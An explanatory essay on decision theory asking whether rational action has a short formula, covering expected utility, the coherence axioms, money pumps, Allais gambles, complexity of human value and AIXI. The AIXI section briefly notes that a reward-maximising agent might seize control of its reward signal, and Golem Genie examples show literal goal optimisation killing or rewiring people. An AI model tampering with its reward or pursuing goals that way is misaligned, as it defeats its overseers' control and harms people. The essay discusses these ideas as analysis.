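# Does rational action have a short formula, or does defining it require a model of the human mind?

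## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain what their acts will lead to. The orthodox rule for how they ought to choose fits on one line: choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is roughly the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (the fitting of means to ends), but lists four major challenges to it: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

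Critics of the one-line answer say that no small formula yields the right act for a human being, and that any adequate definition of rationality has to refer to the human mind. Their argument combines several claims, only one of which conflicts with the one-line answer, so the terms need careful definitions.

The word "right" is ambiguous when applied to actions. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), written by crazy88 and a co-author for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden led 8,000 troops against a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. The attack was right in the sense that it turned out well, but it was irrational because the Swedes had no good reason to expect to win. The dispute over short formulas concerns the rational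 act, the one the agent has most reason to choose at the time.

The word "rational" has also changed meaning. According to *Reasons and rationality*, for about two hundred years English speakers applied it only to things that could possess the faculty of reason, such as people and souls. "Rationality" now also names a state of mind, roughly a coherent one, and decision theory is about coherence. The critics' view may get some of its appeal from the older sense, in which rationality is a feature of minds.

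### The formula and a walk in the rain

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, and an outcome is what results when a given act meets a given state. Each state has a probability, a number between 0 and 1, which decision theorists usually take to measure the agent's own confidence in it. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how strongly the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

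EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of the state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the act yields in it. In this form the formula assumes that the act does not alter the chances of the states. Where it might, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

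| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this walker should take it. A second walker might assign utilities of 2 to getting wet, 4 to staying dry but encumbered, and 8 to staying dry and free. The outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker should leave it.

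The formula therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not just their ranking. Leaving the umbrella at home is in effect a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. For the first walker, staying dry but carrying the umbrella lies halfway up the scale from worst to best, so the lottery would need a 50% chance of the best outcome to be equally good. For the second walker, it lies only a third of the way up, so a 40% chance is more than enough.

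Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned this relation into a method of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, some chance of Cardiff makes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok belongs three quarters of the way up the scale, at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so one person's 10 has no fixed relation to another person's 10.

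Utility in this sense is not the same as money or self-interest. Many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a 50% chance of three million, although the gamble is worth half a million more on average. crazy88 and the co-author give utilities that would make this choice reasonable for someone with no money: 0 for nothing, 1,000 for one million, and 1,500 for three million. The guaranteed million then has an expected utility of 1,000, and the gamble 750. A person can also assign a high utility to a stranger's welfare.

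### Four conditions on preferences

The numbers stand for preferences, and a preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. Some economists treat it as just a pattern of choice, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains choice. Either way, a utility function of the required kind exists only if the preferences satisfy four conditions, called the coherence axioms.

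Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Independence requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A also finds a lottery between B and C at least as good as a lottery between A and C, when both lotteries give the same chance of C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

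Some of these axioms are harder to accept than they look. Completeness requires an agent to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity appears to require people to accept some small chance of death for ten dollars. Many say they would refuse, though the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

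Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the agent does. The theorem describes the pattern of preferences and not how they are produced, so someone who meets the conditions chooses *as if* calculating expected utility, but may not calculate anything. The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to meet the conditions. That takes separate arguments, such as the argument that a person with circular preferences is exposed to sure losses.

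crazy88 and their co-author distinguish three kinds of theory. A normative theory is about what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose, a descriptive theory is about what people actually choose, and a prescriptive theory is about how imperfect agents can choose better. For example, people often keep spending on a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. This is a descriptive finding, and the behavior counts as an error only under a normative theory that treats past spending as irrelevant. The finding that some training in microeconomics makes the error less common is prescriptive. Expected utility theory predicts human choices badly in many situations, but this alone does not settle whether people should follow it. Theorists of bounded rationality, who study good choice under limits of time, memory and computing power, dispute whether the normative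 standard should assume an unlimited agent.

### What makes a formula short

Computer scientists measure how short a description of something can be by its description length, the length of the shortest program that produces it. One line of code can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* digits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than *k* digits. Fewer than one in a million can shrink by more than twenty digits. Switching programming languages changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

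On this measure the expected utility rule is very short. A programmer could write it in a few lines that multiply an act's utility in each state by the probability of that state, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total. But the program can't choose an act until someone supplies the probabilities and the utility function.

A program's description length is also distinct from the amount of computation needed to run it. Perfect play in chess has a very short definition (search every continuation to the end and pick the best move), but no machine could carry it out.

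### Three things the critics might mean

One possibility, which this report calls the length claim, is that the rule for rational action is short but a person's utility function is long. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *post your utility function* gave the example of someone who values owning X at 5, Y at 3 and Z at 1, and may choose any two. Adding the values favours X and Y, for a total of 8. But utilities attach to whole situations, and the values of the parts need not add up. If X is a car and Y a motorbike, the second vehicle may be worth very little to a person who has the first. Thirty numbers can describe a person's wants for thirty possessions if the values add, but if each combination could have its own value, the description would need a table of over a billion entries. That is the maximum, and regularities in what people want would shorten the table, perhaps by a lot.

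Evolution gives a reason to expect a definition of some length. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which is a short criterion, but people did not inherit it as their goal. According to the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, and people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Instead, people inherited many particular desires that helped their ancestors reproduce.

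The critics might instead be making the access claim, that nobody can find a person's utility function without a model of that person's mind. The contributor who opened *post your utility function* had tried to find one by introspection, listing personal wants and giving each a point value. When the contributor asked, "If I had X, would I take Y instead?" and then the reverse, the answer was very often no both times. Two months later, the numbers looked completely wrong. Few people who replied posted their own utility function. One wrote of embodying a utility function without having read access to it, and another remarked that people also have a quantum wave function they cannot write down.

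The double "no" has at least two explanations. The contributor may have had no ranking of X against Y, or may have had one but also overvalued whatever they already held, as people tend to. The answers are the same in both cases, so choosing between the explanations takes some theory of how the mind produced them. This illustrates the access claim, which concerns how an observer (or the person concerned) comes to know what to write in the blank and leaves the rule around the blank unchanged.

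The criterion claim is much stronger. It is the view that the rule for right choice itself depends on facts about minds. To distinguish it from the other two claims, consider two agents with the same options, probabilities and utilities but different minds. Under the expected utility rule, the same act is always right for both, ties aside. A defender of the criterion claim must hold that the right act sometimes differs, for example because one agent forgets more or reasons more slowly.

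One can consistently accept the length claim and reject the criterion claim. Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, and it gets no longer when applied to a star cluster whose masses and positions may take volumes to catalogue. The essay *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, on Read the Sequences, comes close to this position. It defines instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values" and takes decision theory to be the set of laws underlying rational action. As an example of a general thought that needs the concept of rationality, it gives the claim that rational agents maximise "the probabilistic expectation of a coherent utility function". The essay concedes that nobody can carry out the full mathematics on most real problems, so there is a further art to achieving one's values "from inside a human mind", which includes learning one's own flaws and overcoming one's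 biases. It thus uses psychology in its prescriptive theory, while its normative standard still fits on one line.

The opposite combination is also possible. A man who cares only about how much money he leaves his daughter has a very short utility function. If he is bad at arithmetic, a defender of the criterion claim can still hold that what is rational for him depends on his poor arithmetic.

### An argument from 2009

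Two LessWrong users, Psy-Kosh and cousin_it, argued about much of this in 2009. Psy-Kosh was deriving decision theory step by step from the maxim "Don't Be Stupid", which meant never accepting an automatic loss when one could do better without risking worse. For example, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer a lottery between the two to B for certain, because the lottery cannot turn out worse than B and may turn out better.

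cousin_it granted the mathematics and doubted the whole enterprise. Build a chess player that maximises expected utility, the complaint went, and it will win by taking the opponent's children hostage. Psy-Kosh answered that a proper utility function would contain terms for everything people care about, including winning by actually playing chess and not having children kidnapped. Writing such a function out would be very hard, and "any simple one is going to get it WRONG". But that, Psy-Kosh held, counted against bad utility functions and left decision theory untouched. This is the length claim, from a defender of the formula.

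According to cousin_it, the difficulty did count against the concept. "Human beings aren't goal systems", cousin_it wrote, and people don't add their concerns into one total, just as a car doesn't add its speedometer reading to its fuel gauge reading. If they did, they would each give all they could to one charity. When a person smells cooking and wanders into the kitchen, a circuit that reacts to food explains the behavior better than a ranking of possible worlds does.

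These arguments against the formula are weaker than they sound. Another participant pointed out that a donor who splits a thousand dollars between Oxfam and the WWF may want to be seen to care about both famine and wildlife. The split would then rule out one guess about the donor's utility function but not others. The same participant admitted that this makes the theory worryingly hard to refute. cousin_it conceded that none of this proves that people lack a utility function. The kitchen example is about the mechanism behind people's choices, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover. Even if people plainly fail to maximise anything, that is a fact about how they behave. cousin_it's proposal to predict people from their tendencies rather than their goals is also descriptive, and doesn't include a rival rule for what anyone should do.

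cousin_it also makes a stronger objection, that "Reality doesn't contain preference rankings over all possible situations" and that forcing it into such rankings might hurt people. This denies completeness. If a person has no ranking of two outcomes, then no utility function, however long, represents what that person prefers, so Psy-Kosh cannot reply that the function was just badly written. Psy-Kosh would have to argue that the person ought to form a ranking. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Many hold that it constrains only the judgements a person makes and never obliges anyone to make one. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the person could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions.

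## The case for a short formula

Defenders of the one-line rule usually argue for it from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Each looks modest alone, but anyone who accepts all four already ranks options by expected utility. None of the axioms refers to memory, emotion or species, so if they apply to rational agents at all, they apply to humans and nonhumans alike, and the criterion claim (that the rule itself depends on facts about minds) is false. The dispute is therefore over whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms.

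### How the axioms produce a utility function

In symbols, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives an agent who satisfies the four axioms, and no other agent, a function *u* such that the agent finds a lottery X at least as good as a lottery Y exactly when

Σ P_X(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ P_Y(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and P_X(*o*) is the chance that X yields *o*.

The proof constructs *u* from the agent's preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity put them in a single order, so there is a best one and a worst one. Independence, in its strict form, requires anyone who prefers X to Y to prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z at the same odds. The agent must therefore prefer whichever lottery between the best and worst outcomes gives the higher chance of the best. Continuity guarantees that every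 outcome in the middle is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. Only one such lottery matches each outcome, because changing the chance of the best outcome would make the lottery better or worse. The outcome's utility, *u*, is the chance of the best outcome in the matching lottery.

We can now replace each outcome in any lottery with the equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery can end only in the best or worst outcome, and its chance of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. That sum is the expected utility, and the agent wants it as high as possible.

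The traveller gave Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok 0.75 and Amsterdam 0. Suppose a travel agent offers them a mystery trip with a 20% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance each of Bangkok and Amsterdam. Bangkok is as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, so the mystery trip is as good as a 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5 chance of Cardiff. The traveller should choose a guaranteed trip to Bangkok over the mystery trip.

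The multiplying and adding in the formula therefore follow from the axioms, which many other short rules violate. For example, judging every lottery by its worst possible result violates the continuity axiom. Someone who follows this rule prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to nothing, but no lottery between $10 and nothing is worth $5 to them, because every such lottery might end in nothing.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage, an American statistician, removed that assumption by deriving the probabilities from preferences too. Suppose a woman can have $100 if it snows in Oslo on Christmas Day, or $100 if a certain horse wins a race. If she prefers to bet on the snow, she treats snow as likelier, however much she values $100, because the prize is the same. One can put a number on how likely she thinks snow is by comparing it with events such as a run of coin tosses,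 which can divide the possibilities into as many equally likely parts as needed. Savage's seven axioms guarantee that enough such comparisons exist. An agent who satisfies them ranks acts by expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, separates these axioms into coherence axioms, such as transitivity, and structure axioms, which require the agent to have a complete set of preferences over a rich enough range of options. (Most writers also count completeness as a coherence axiom, as in the definitions used so far.) Anyone who maximises expected utility must be coherent in Wedgwood's sense. The structure axioms are included because the proof needs them. If utility only redescribes a ranking, an agent with gaps in the ranking has no single utility function. But if the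 strength of a preference is a real psychological quantity, such an agent might have a utility function that the theorem cannot establish.

Wedgwood rejects utility, understood as a measure of subjective preference, and argues that rational choices maximise expected goodness. This is a serious disagreement about what the numbers measure, but the rule still multiplies values by probabilities and adds the results, so it is just as short.

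### Paying to go in circles

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a scholar in 1955 whose dean offers three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The scholar will give up $500 for one step in prestige, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the scholar won't give up $1,000 for two steps, and so prefers assistant to full.

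Suppose the scholar holds the full professorship and the dean charges $20 a trade, as Gustafsson's dean does. The scholar pays to move to the assistant professorship, then to the associate professorship, then back to the full professorship. The scholar now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would make the same trades again. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of the full professorship would have to be greater than itself.

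A scholar who knows the dean's plan can avoid being exploited by stopping after one trade. At the last trade, the scholar would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second trade would lead to the full professorship minus some money. The scholar would rather keep the assistant professorship. Gustafsson concludes that the standard version of the argument isn't very convincing, and changes the order of the offers.

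In the new version, the dean first offers to let the scholar keep the full professorship for a dollar. If the scholar refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship, and after another refusal, the assistant professorship. A scholar who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship. The scholar reasons backwards from the final offer, where they would take the assistant professorship over the full one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the scholar would take associate. That makes the opening offer a choice between the full professorship less a dollar and the associate professorship. If the scholar values the full professorship over the associate one by more than a dollar, they pay for something they could have kept for free. With more rounds, they can end up paying more than a million dollars, provided that small changes in money don't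 disturb the cycle.

Gustafsson lists the argument's premises. The scholar must be willing to pay some amount, however small, for a preferred option. Only options that are still open may bear on a choice. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have for free. And the mere possibility of such a situation, however unlikely, must be enough, on the ground that whether people are rational can't depend on their luck in never meeting such a dean. The dean serves only to expose a conflict among the scholar's preferences.

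Critics of the argument ask why the scholar should treat the lost three dollars as a reason to reform and ignore what the money bought, which was three trades that each looked like an improvement. Inconsistent valuations can also spread. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2 and, through further trades, between almost any two bundles of apples and money. Such a person could value becoming more coherent at any price, or becoming less coherent at the same price.

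Part of this can be answered. The full professorship and the full professorship less a dollar differ only in salary, which the scholar cares about. The comparisons in the cycle all trade prestige against salary, so they are more open to doubt. But the argument doesn't show which of the three the scholar should give up, or provide a motive for giving one up. Gustafsson accepts the second limit, since he doesn't intend the argument to show that acyclic preferences are useful. The argument supports a verdict about rationality, which is enough to defend a normative formula but not to predict that agents will become coherent.

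### The Allais gambles

Cyclic preferences are easy to give up once one notices them. Independence is a harder case. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices between gambles in which many sensible people violate it. One version uses these numbers:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
| Pair 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

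Many people choose 1A because they don't think $3,000 more is worth even a small risk of getting nothing. They then choose 2B because they will probably get nothing either way, and the larger prize seems worth a one-point lower chance of winning.

No utility function permits both choices. Write U(24), U(27) and U(0) for the utilities of the two prizes and of nothing. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

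U(24) > (33/34) × U(27) + (1/34) × U(0)

Multiply both sides by 0.34:

0.34 × U(24) > 0.33 × U(27) + 0.01 × U(0)

Then add 0.66 × U(0) to both sides:

0.34 × U(24) + 0.66 × U(0) > 0.33 × U(27) + 0.67 × U(0)

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side is the expected utility of 2B, so anyone who prefers 1A must also prefer 2A. The derivation doesn't depend on the size of any utility, so this holds however little the person values the extra $3,000 and however much they would hate to win nothing.

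Pair 2 gives the agent a 34% chance of getting the option they would choose in Pair 1. A 34% chance of 1A is 2A, and a 34% chance of 1B is 2B, since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33. Under independence, an agent's preference between two options must not reverse merely because both are made subject to the same chance.

Someone with the Allais preferences will also pay for something she could have for free. Suppose Ann faces the door, and if it opens she may choose between 1A and 1B. She knows she would take the certain $24,000, so her present prospect is 2A. But she prefers 2B, so she will pay a small sum now, say a dollar, to have somebody bind her to 1B. She could have had the same prospect without paying, by choosing 1B when the door opened. Defenders of independence conclude that Ann's preferences are at fault. Those who defend Ann can reply that she should plan to choose 1B and stick to the plan,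 which would save her the dollar. They can also count her regret at giving up a certain $24,000 as part of the outcome, which changes the problem to which the formula applies.

In this case, the axioms forbid a combination of choices that many thoughtful people make without any sense of error, so defenders of the axioms have to show that these people are mistaken. Gustafsson holds that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity.

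### Options that a person cannot compare

In 2009, cousin_it objected that people have no ranking of all possible situations, which is an objection to completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses the standard example, a choice between careers as a clarinettist and in law. A reasonable person may not want to judge either career at least as good as the other.

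Having a preferential gap between two options is different from finding them equally good. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives a test for telling the two apart. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if someone adds a dollar to it. But a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. That person has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, since the person can pick arbitrarily.

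Thornley argues that no theorem shows that advanced AI systems must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, though AI safety researchers commonly claim that such theorems exist. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are about axioms and have no bearing on exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result about which policies avoid being dominated, assumes completeness and transitivity.

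That leaves money pumps, and the simplest one for gaps in preference is weak. Suppose a collector owns the egg and can either keep it or move on to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The collector has no preference between the egg and the album, so moving on seems permissible. The collector also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so choosing the egg minus a dollar seems permissible too. The collector has then lost a dollar for nothing. But nothing forced the collector to take this route, and the collector might have simply swapped the egg for the album.

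Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you previously turned down, which rules out even the chance of loss. Under this policy, a collector who gave up the egg would take the album. The policy never requires anyone with transitive preferences and foresight to act against a preference. Suppose it did, and a woman who had passed up A had to refuse B because she prefers A to B, and accept C although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. Everything she could reach by passing up A was therefore worse than A, so with foresight she would have kept A.

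Gustafsson had anticipated this line of defence, and objects that it gives weight to an option that no longer exists. When the collector chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the undamaged egg is gone, and to let it affect the choice is to treat a sunk cost as a reason. Gustafsson also constructs a pump that compels the collector to pay. The trader makes four offers for the egg, in this order:

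1. the egg minus one dollar
2. the egg minus two dollars
3. the album
4. the album minus one dollar

Accepting any offer ends the series, and a collector who refuses all four keeps the egg for free. The argument assumes that a dollar or two never makes the egg and the album comparable. At offer 4 the collector might therefore accept the album minus a dollar, since it is not comparable to the egg. Knowing this, a cautious collector takes the album at offer 3, because refusing risks getting the same album minus a dollar and can't lead to anything better. At offer 2 the collector is then choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and might take either. So at offer 1 the collector pays a dollar to avoid the risk of paying two.

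The argument depends on the collector's caution, which is open to doubt. The danger at offer 1 comes entirely from what the collector might do at offer 2, and the collector can refuse every offer without acting against any preference. Anyone who trusts themselves to do so has no reason to pay. Gustafsson's reply depends on the premise that only the options still open matter. If that is right, the collector has no reason to refuse at offer 2, even after promising to.

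Other critics of Thornley doubt that an agent who follows the policy still has preference gaps. They ask how a collector who will always take the album over the egg minus a dollar differs from one who prefers the album. One critic suggests that such an agent may behave as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game and then followed it. Proving this would give a weaker theorem of the same kind as the old ones. But the collector's choice depends on earlier offers. If the undamaged egg had never been on offer, the collector could have taken the egg minus a dollar over the album, so no single ranking of the items fits both choices.

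On balance, exploitation arguments make a good case against cycles and a disputable case against gaps. This affects the other axioms too, since, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. (His pump against cycles does not.)

Completeness may also require less than it seems. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition, meaning how one would rank two options if one compared them. A calculator works out any sum with a small procedure instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers. A person could likewise have complete preferences without keeping a list of all possible situations in their head, which answers cousin_it's worry about storage. But people may not have such a procedure, and if they do, it may not rank the clarinet and the law the same way on Monday and on Friday.

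Giving up completeness would not make the rule much longer either. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that an agent who satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms, but cannot compare some lotteries, can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. The rule becomes "never take an option when another is better by this test". This rule is still short and contains no psychology, but it often permits several options.

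### A short rule with a long input

The formula works with any utility function, and the axioms don't limit what that function may be about. De Blanc argues in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* that the calculation takes place in the mind but can be about anything the mind can represent, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones. Such preferences still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. De Blanc is responding to the view that people must be choosing among anticipated experiences, because only the state of a person's mind can affect that person's decisions. On this view, even someone who dies for others does it for a last moment of satisfaction. A commenter on the essay tests the view with a choice between two pills. One will cure your dying friend but leave you convinced for life that the friend died, while the other will let the friend die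 and leave you happily convinced that the friend recovered. Most people would presumably choose the cure.

Defenders of a short formula claim that one short rule applies to everyone and takes human values as its input, and that only the values need a long description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, has been the main advocate of the view that human values are this complex. He argues in *Complexity of value* that anyone who tried to write an AI that did the right things without looking further at human beings would have to give it a utility function containing a large amount of data.

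The longer text of *Complexity of value*, an article on the former explanatory site Arbital, begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Happiness may not account for the whole list, even though a little more freedom usually makes people a little happier. A very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom. It could produce a vast number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks that future lacks something values more than happiness.

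Arbital contrasts human values with the search for truth, which does seem to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same brains later worked out the motions of the planets. On this view, values have no such core, so a person or machine that has learned the right answers to some questions of value may fail on the next one. Small omissions might also be disastrous. An agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing part required that whoever lives the life be conscious.

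These are intuitions about examples, and the more technical argument for them is weaker than it looks. Arbital argues from the fact that few long strings of data can be compressed. That tells us what to expect of a string picked at random, but human values, which come from evolution and culture, weren't picked at random. Arbital also allows that a tiny program might in principle identify human values by re-running evolutionary histories until it found a species like ours. The thesis is therefore about methods that people could use in practice and that would be acceptable, and it excludes short, indirect instructions such as "find out what people want". Such an instruction is short because it leaves out the details of what people want. Whoever follows it has to get those details from human minds, so the access claim applies.

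Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explicitly combine the two halves of the division. They replace "intelligence" with "optimization power", the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals are, and apply it to people, animals and machines alike. They imagine a Golem Genie, which has enormous power, takes every instruction literally, and will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each in an endless loop. If it is told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it is told to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie on the ground.

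The Genie is a good test of any theory that someone has written down, but it can't exclude a simple theory that nobody has thought of yet. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore add evidence from cognitive science, some of which supports the access claim instead. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One reason given was "I like her smile", although the woman originally chosen looked solemn. This is evidence that people don't know why they choose as they do, but their values could still have a short formula.

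In some situations, the way the brain chooses actions resembles a short rule with complicated inputs. Muehlhauser and Helm report that neuroscientists had found neurons in primates that encode the expected value of each available action, and that the brain sometimes simply executes the action with the highest value. These values come from several systems, including one that repeats whatever brought rewards before and one that pursues represented goals, and they shift with attention and with what a person owns. But some of the complication may be error. A person who values a mug more after acquiring it does not necessarily care about keeping possessions for its own sake, and Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people's values might become simpler if people reflected on them with better information.

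One also cannot infer the length of a utility function from the future it would produce. One LessWrong contributor imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human being, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of maximal pleasure. Its utility function is longer than ours, yet it would create a monotonous universe. Conversely, "win at Go" is a short goal, but the programs that achieve it are intricate. Even an intricate outcome can have a short description. If a short program can list the possible outcomes and a short utility function picks out one of them as best, then "list them all and take the best" is a short description of that outcome. The richness and variety of human life are therefore weak evidence that human values require a long description.

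### AIXI, the formula with the blanks filled in

The expected utility rule has two blanks, for probabilities and for utilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula in 2000 that appears to fill both. It describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which exchanges signals with an environment in steps. At each step the agent performs an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. At step *k*, with a lifetime of *m* steps, AIXI chooses

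*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The alternating "max" and "Σ" represent planning. The agent assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and it averages over the observations and rewards it might receive in between. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The last sum gives the weights for the average by adding up 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) for every program *q* that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in binary digits. A program ten digits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI therefore treats every computable environment as possible but gives simpler ones more weight.

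This is probably the most literal one-line definition of rational action, and it contains no facts about human beings. No computer can run it, since it requires a sum over all programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter's computable version considers only programs up to a length *l* that run for at most *t* steps. Choosing each action then takes time proportional to *t* × 2^*l*, so every extra bit of program length doubles the time. A defender can reply that a definition may be short even if nobody can carry it out, as is true of perfect chess.

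But AIXI still needs a reward signal in place of the utility function, and the formula doesn't specify what the rewards are for. If AIXI is to pursue what people value, some person or device has to send high rewards for the right things, and the instructions for sending them have to cover everything on Frankena's list. The agent might also find it easier to seize control of the signal than to earn the rewards. Muehlhauser and Helm mention this as a reason to set aside reward-maximising agents, and prefer agents with a utility function defined on states of the world.

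The other hidden input is the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. The choice of machine has little effect on description length, and its effect on prediction shrinks as evidence comes in, but its effect on action can be permanent. Jan Leike and Hutter showed this in 2015 in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, even a foolish one, they construct a reference machine on which one of the simplest hypotheses is that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it. Because it never departs from the policy, it never gets the evidence that would show the hypothesis is false.

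Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy meets one weak but common standard of optimality, which is that no alternative does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of reference machine. A defender could insist on a simple reference machine with no strange threats built into it, and ordinary programming languages would presumably qualify. But a machine's simplicity is measured by its description on some other machine, so the choice would still depend on a machine. Anyone who specifies AIXI has to supply some prior view of which worlds are likely, just as anyone who uses the expected utility rule has to supply probabilities.

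## The case that the standard comes from human nature

Defenders of the expected utility rule leave each agent to supply the probabilities and utilities. Patrick Suppes, an American philosopher who had worked on the mathematics of rational preference, came to believe that this leaves out most of what makes a choice rational. Suppes (2009) argued in *Neuropsychological Foundations of Philosophy* that the theory of choice needs a psychological foundation, and that norms can be studied empirically in the same way. If the standard of right choice rests on facts about minds, the criterion claim is true. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and John McDowell also tied the standard to human nature, with quite different arguments.

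### Where beliefs and choices come from

Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti built the modern theory on an agent's personal probabilities. They required these to be coherent but, Suppes complains, said very little about how people arrive at them. An experimental physicist and a distinguished professor of English literature may both have coherent probabilities for the result of a physics experiment, yet almost everyone would rather rely on the physicist's, because they are based on years of laboratory work.

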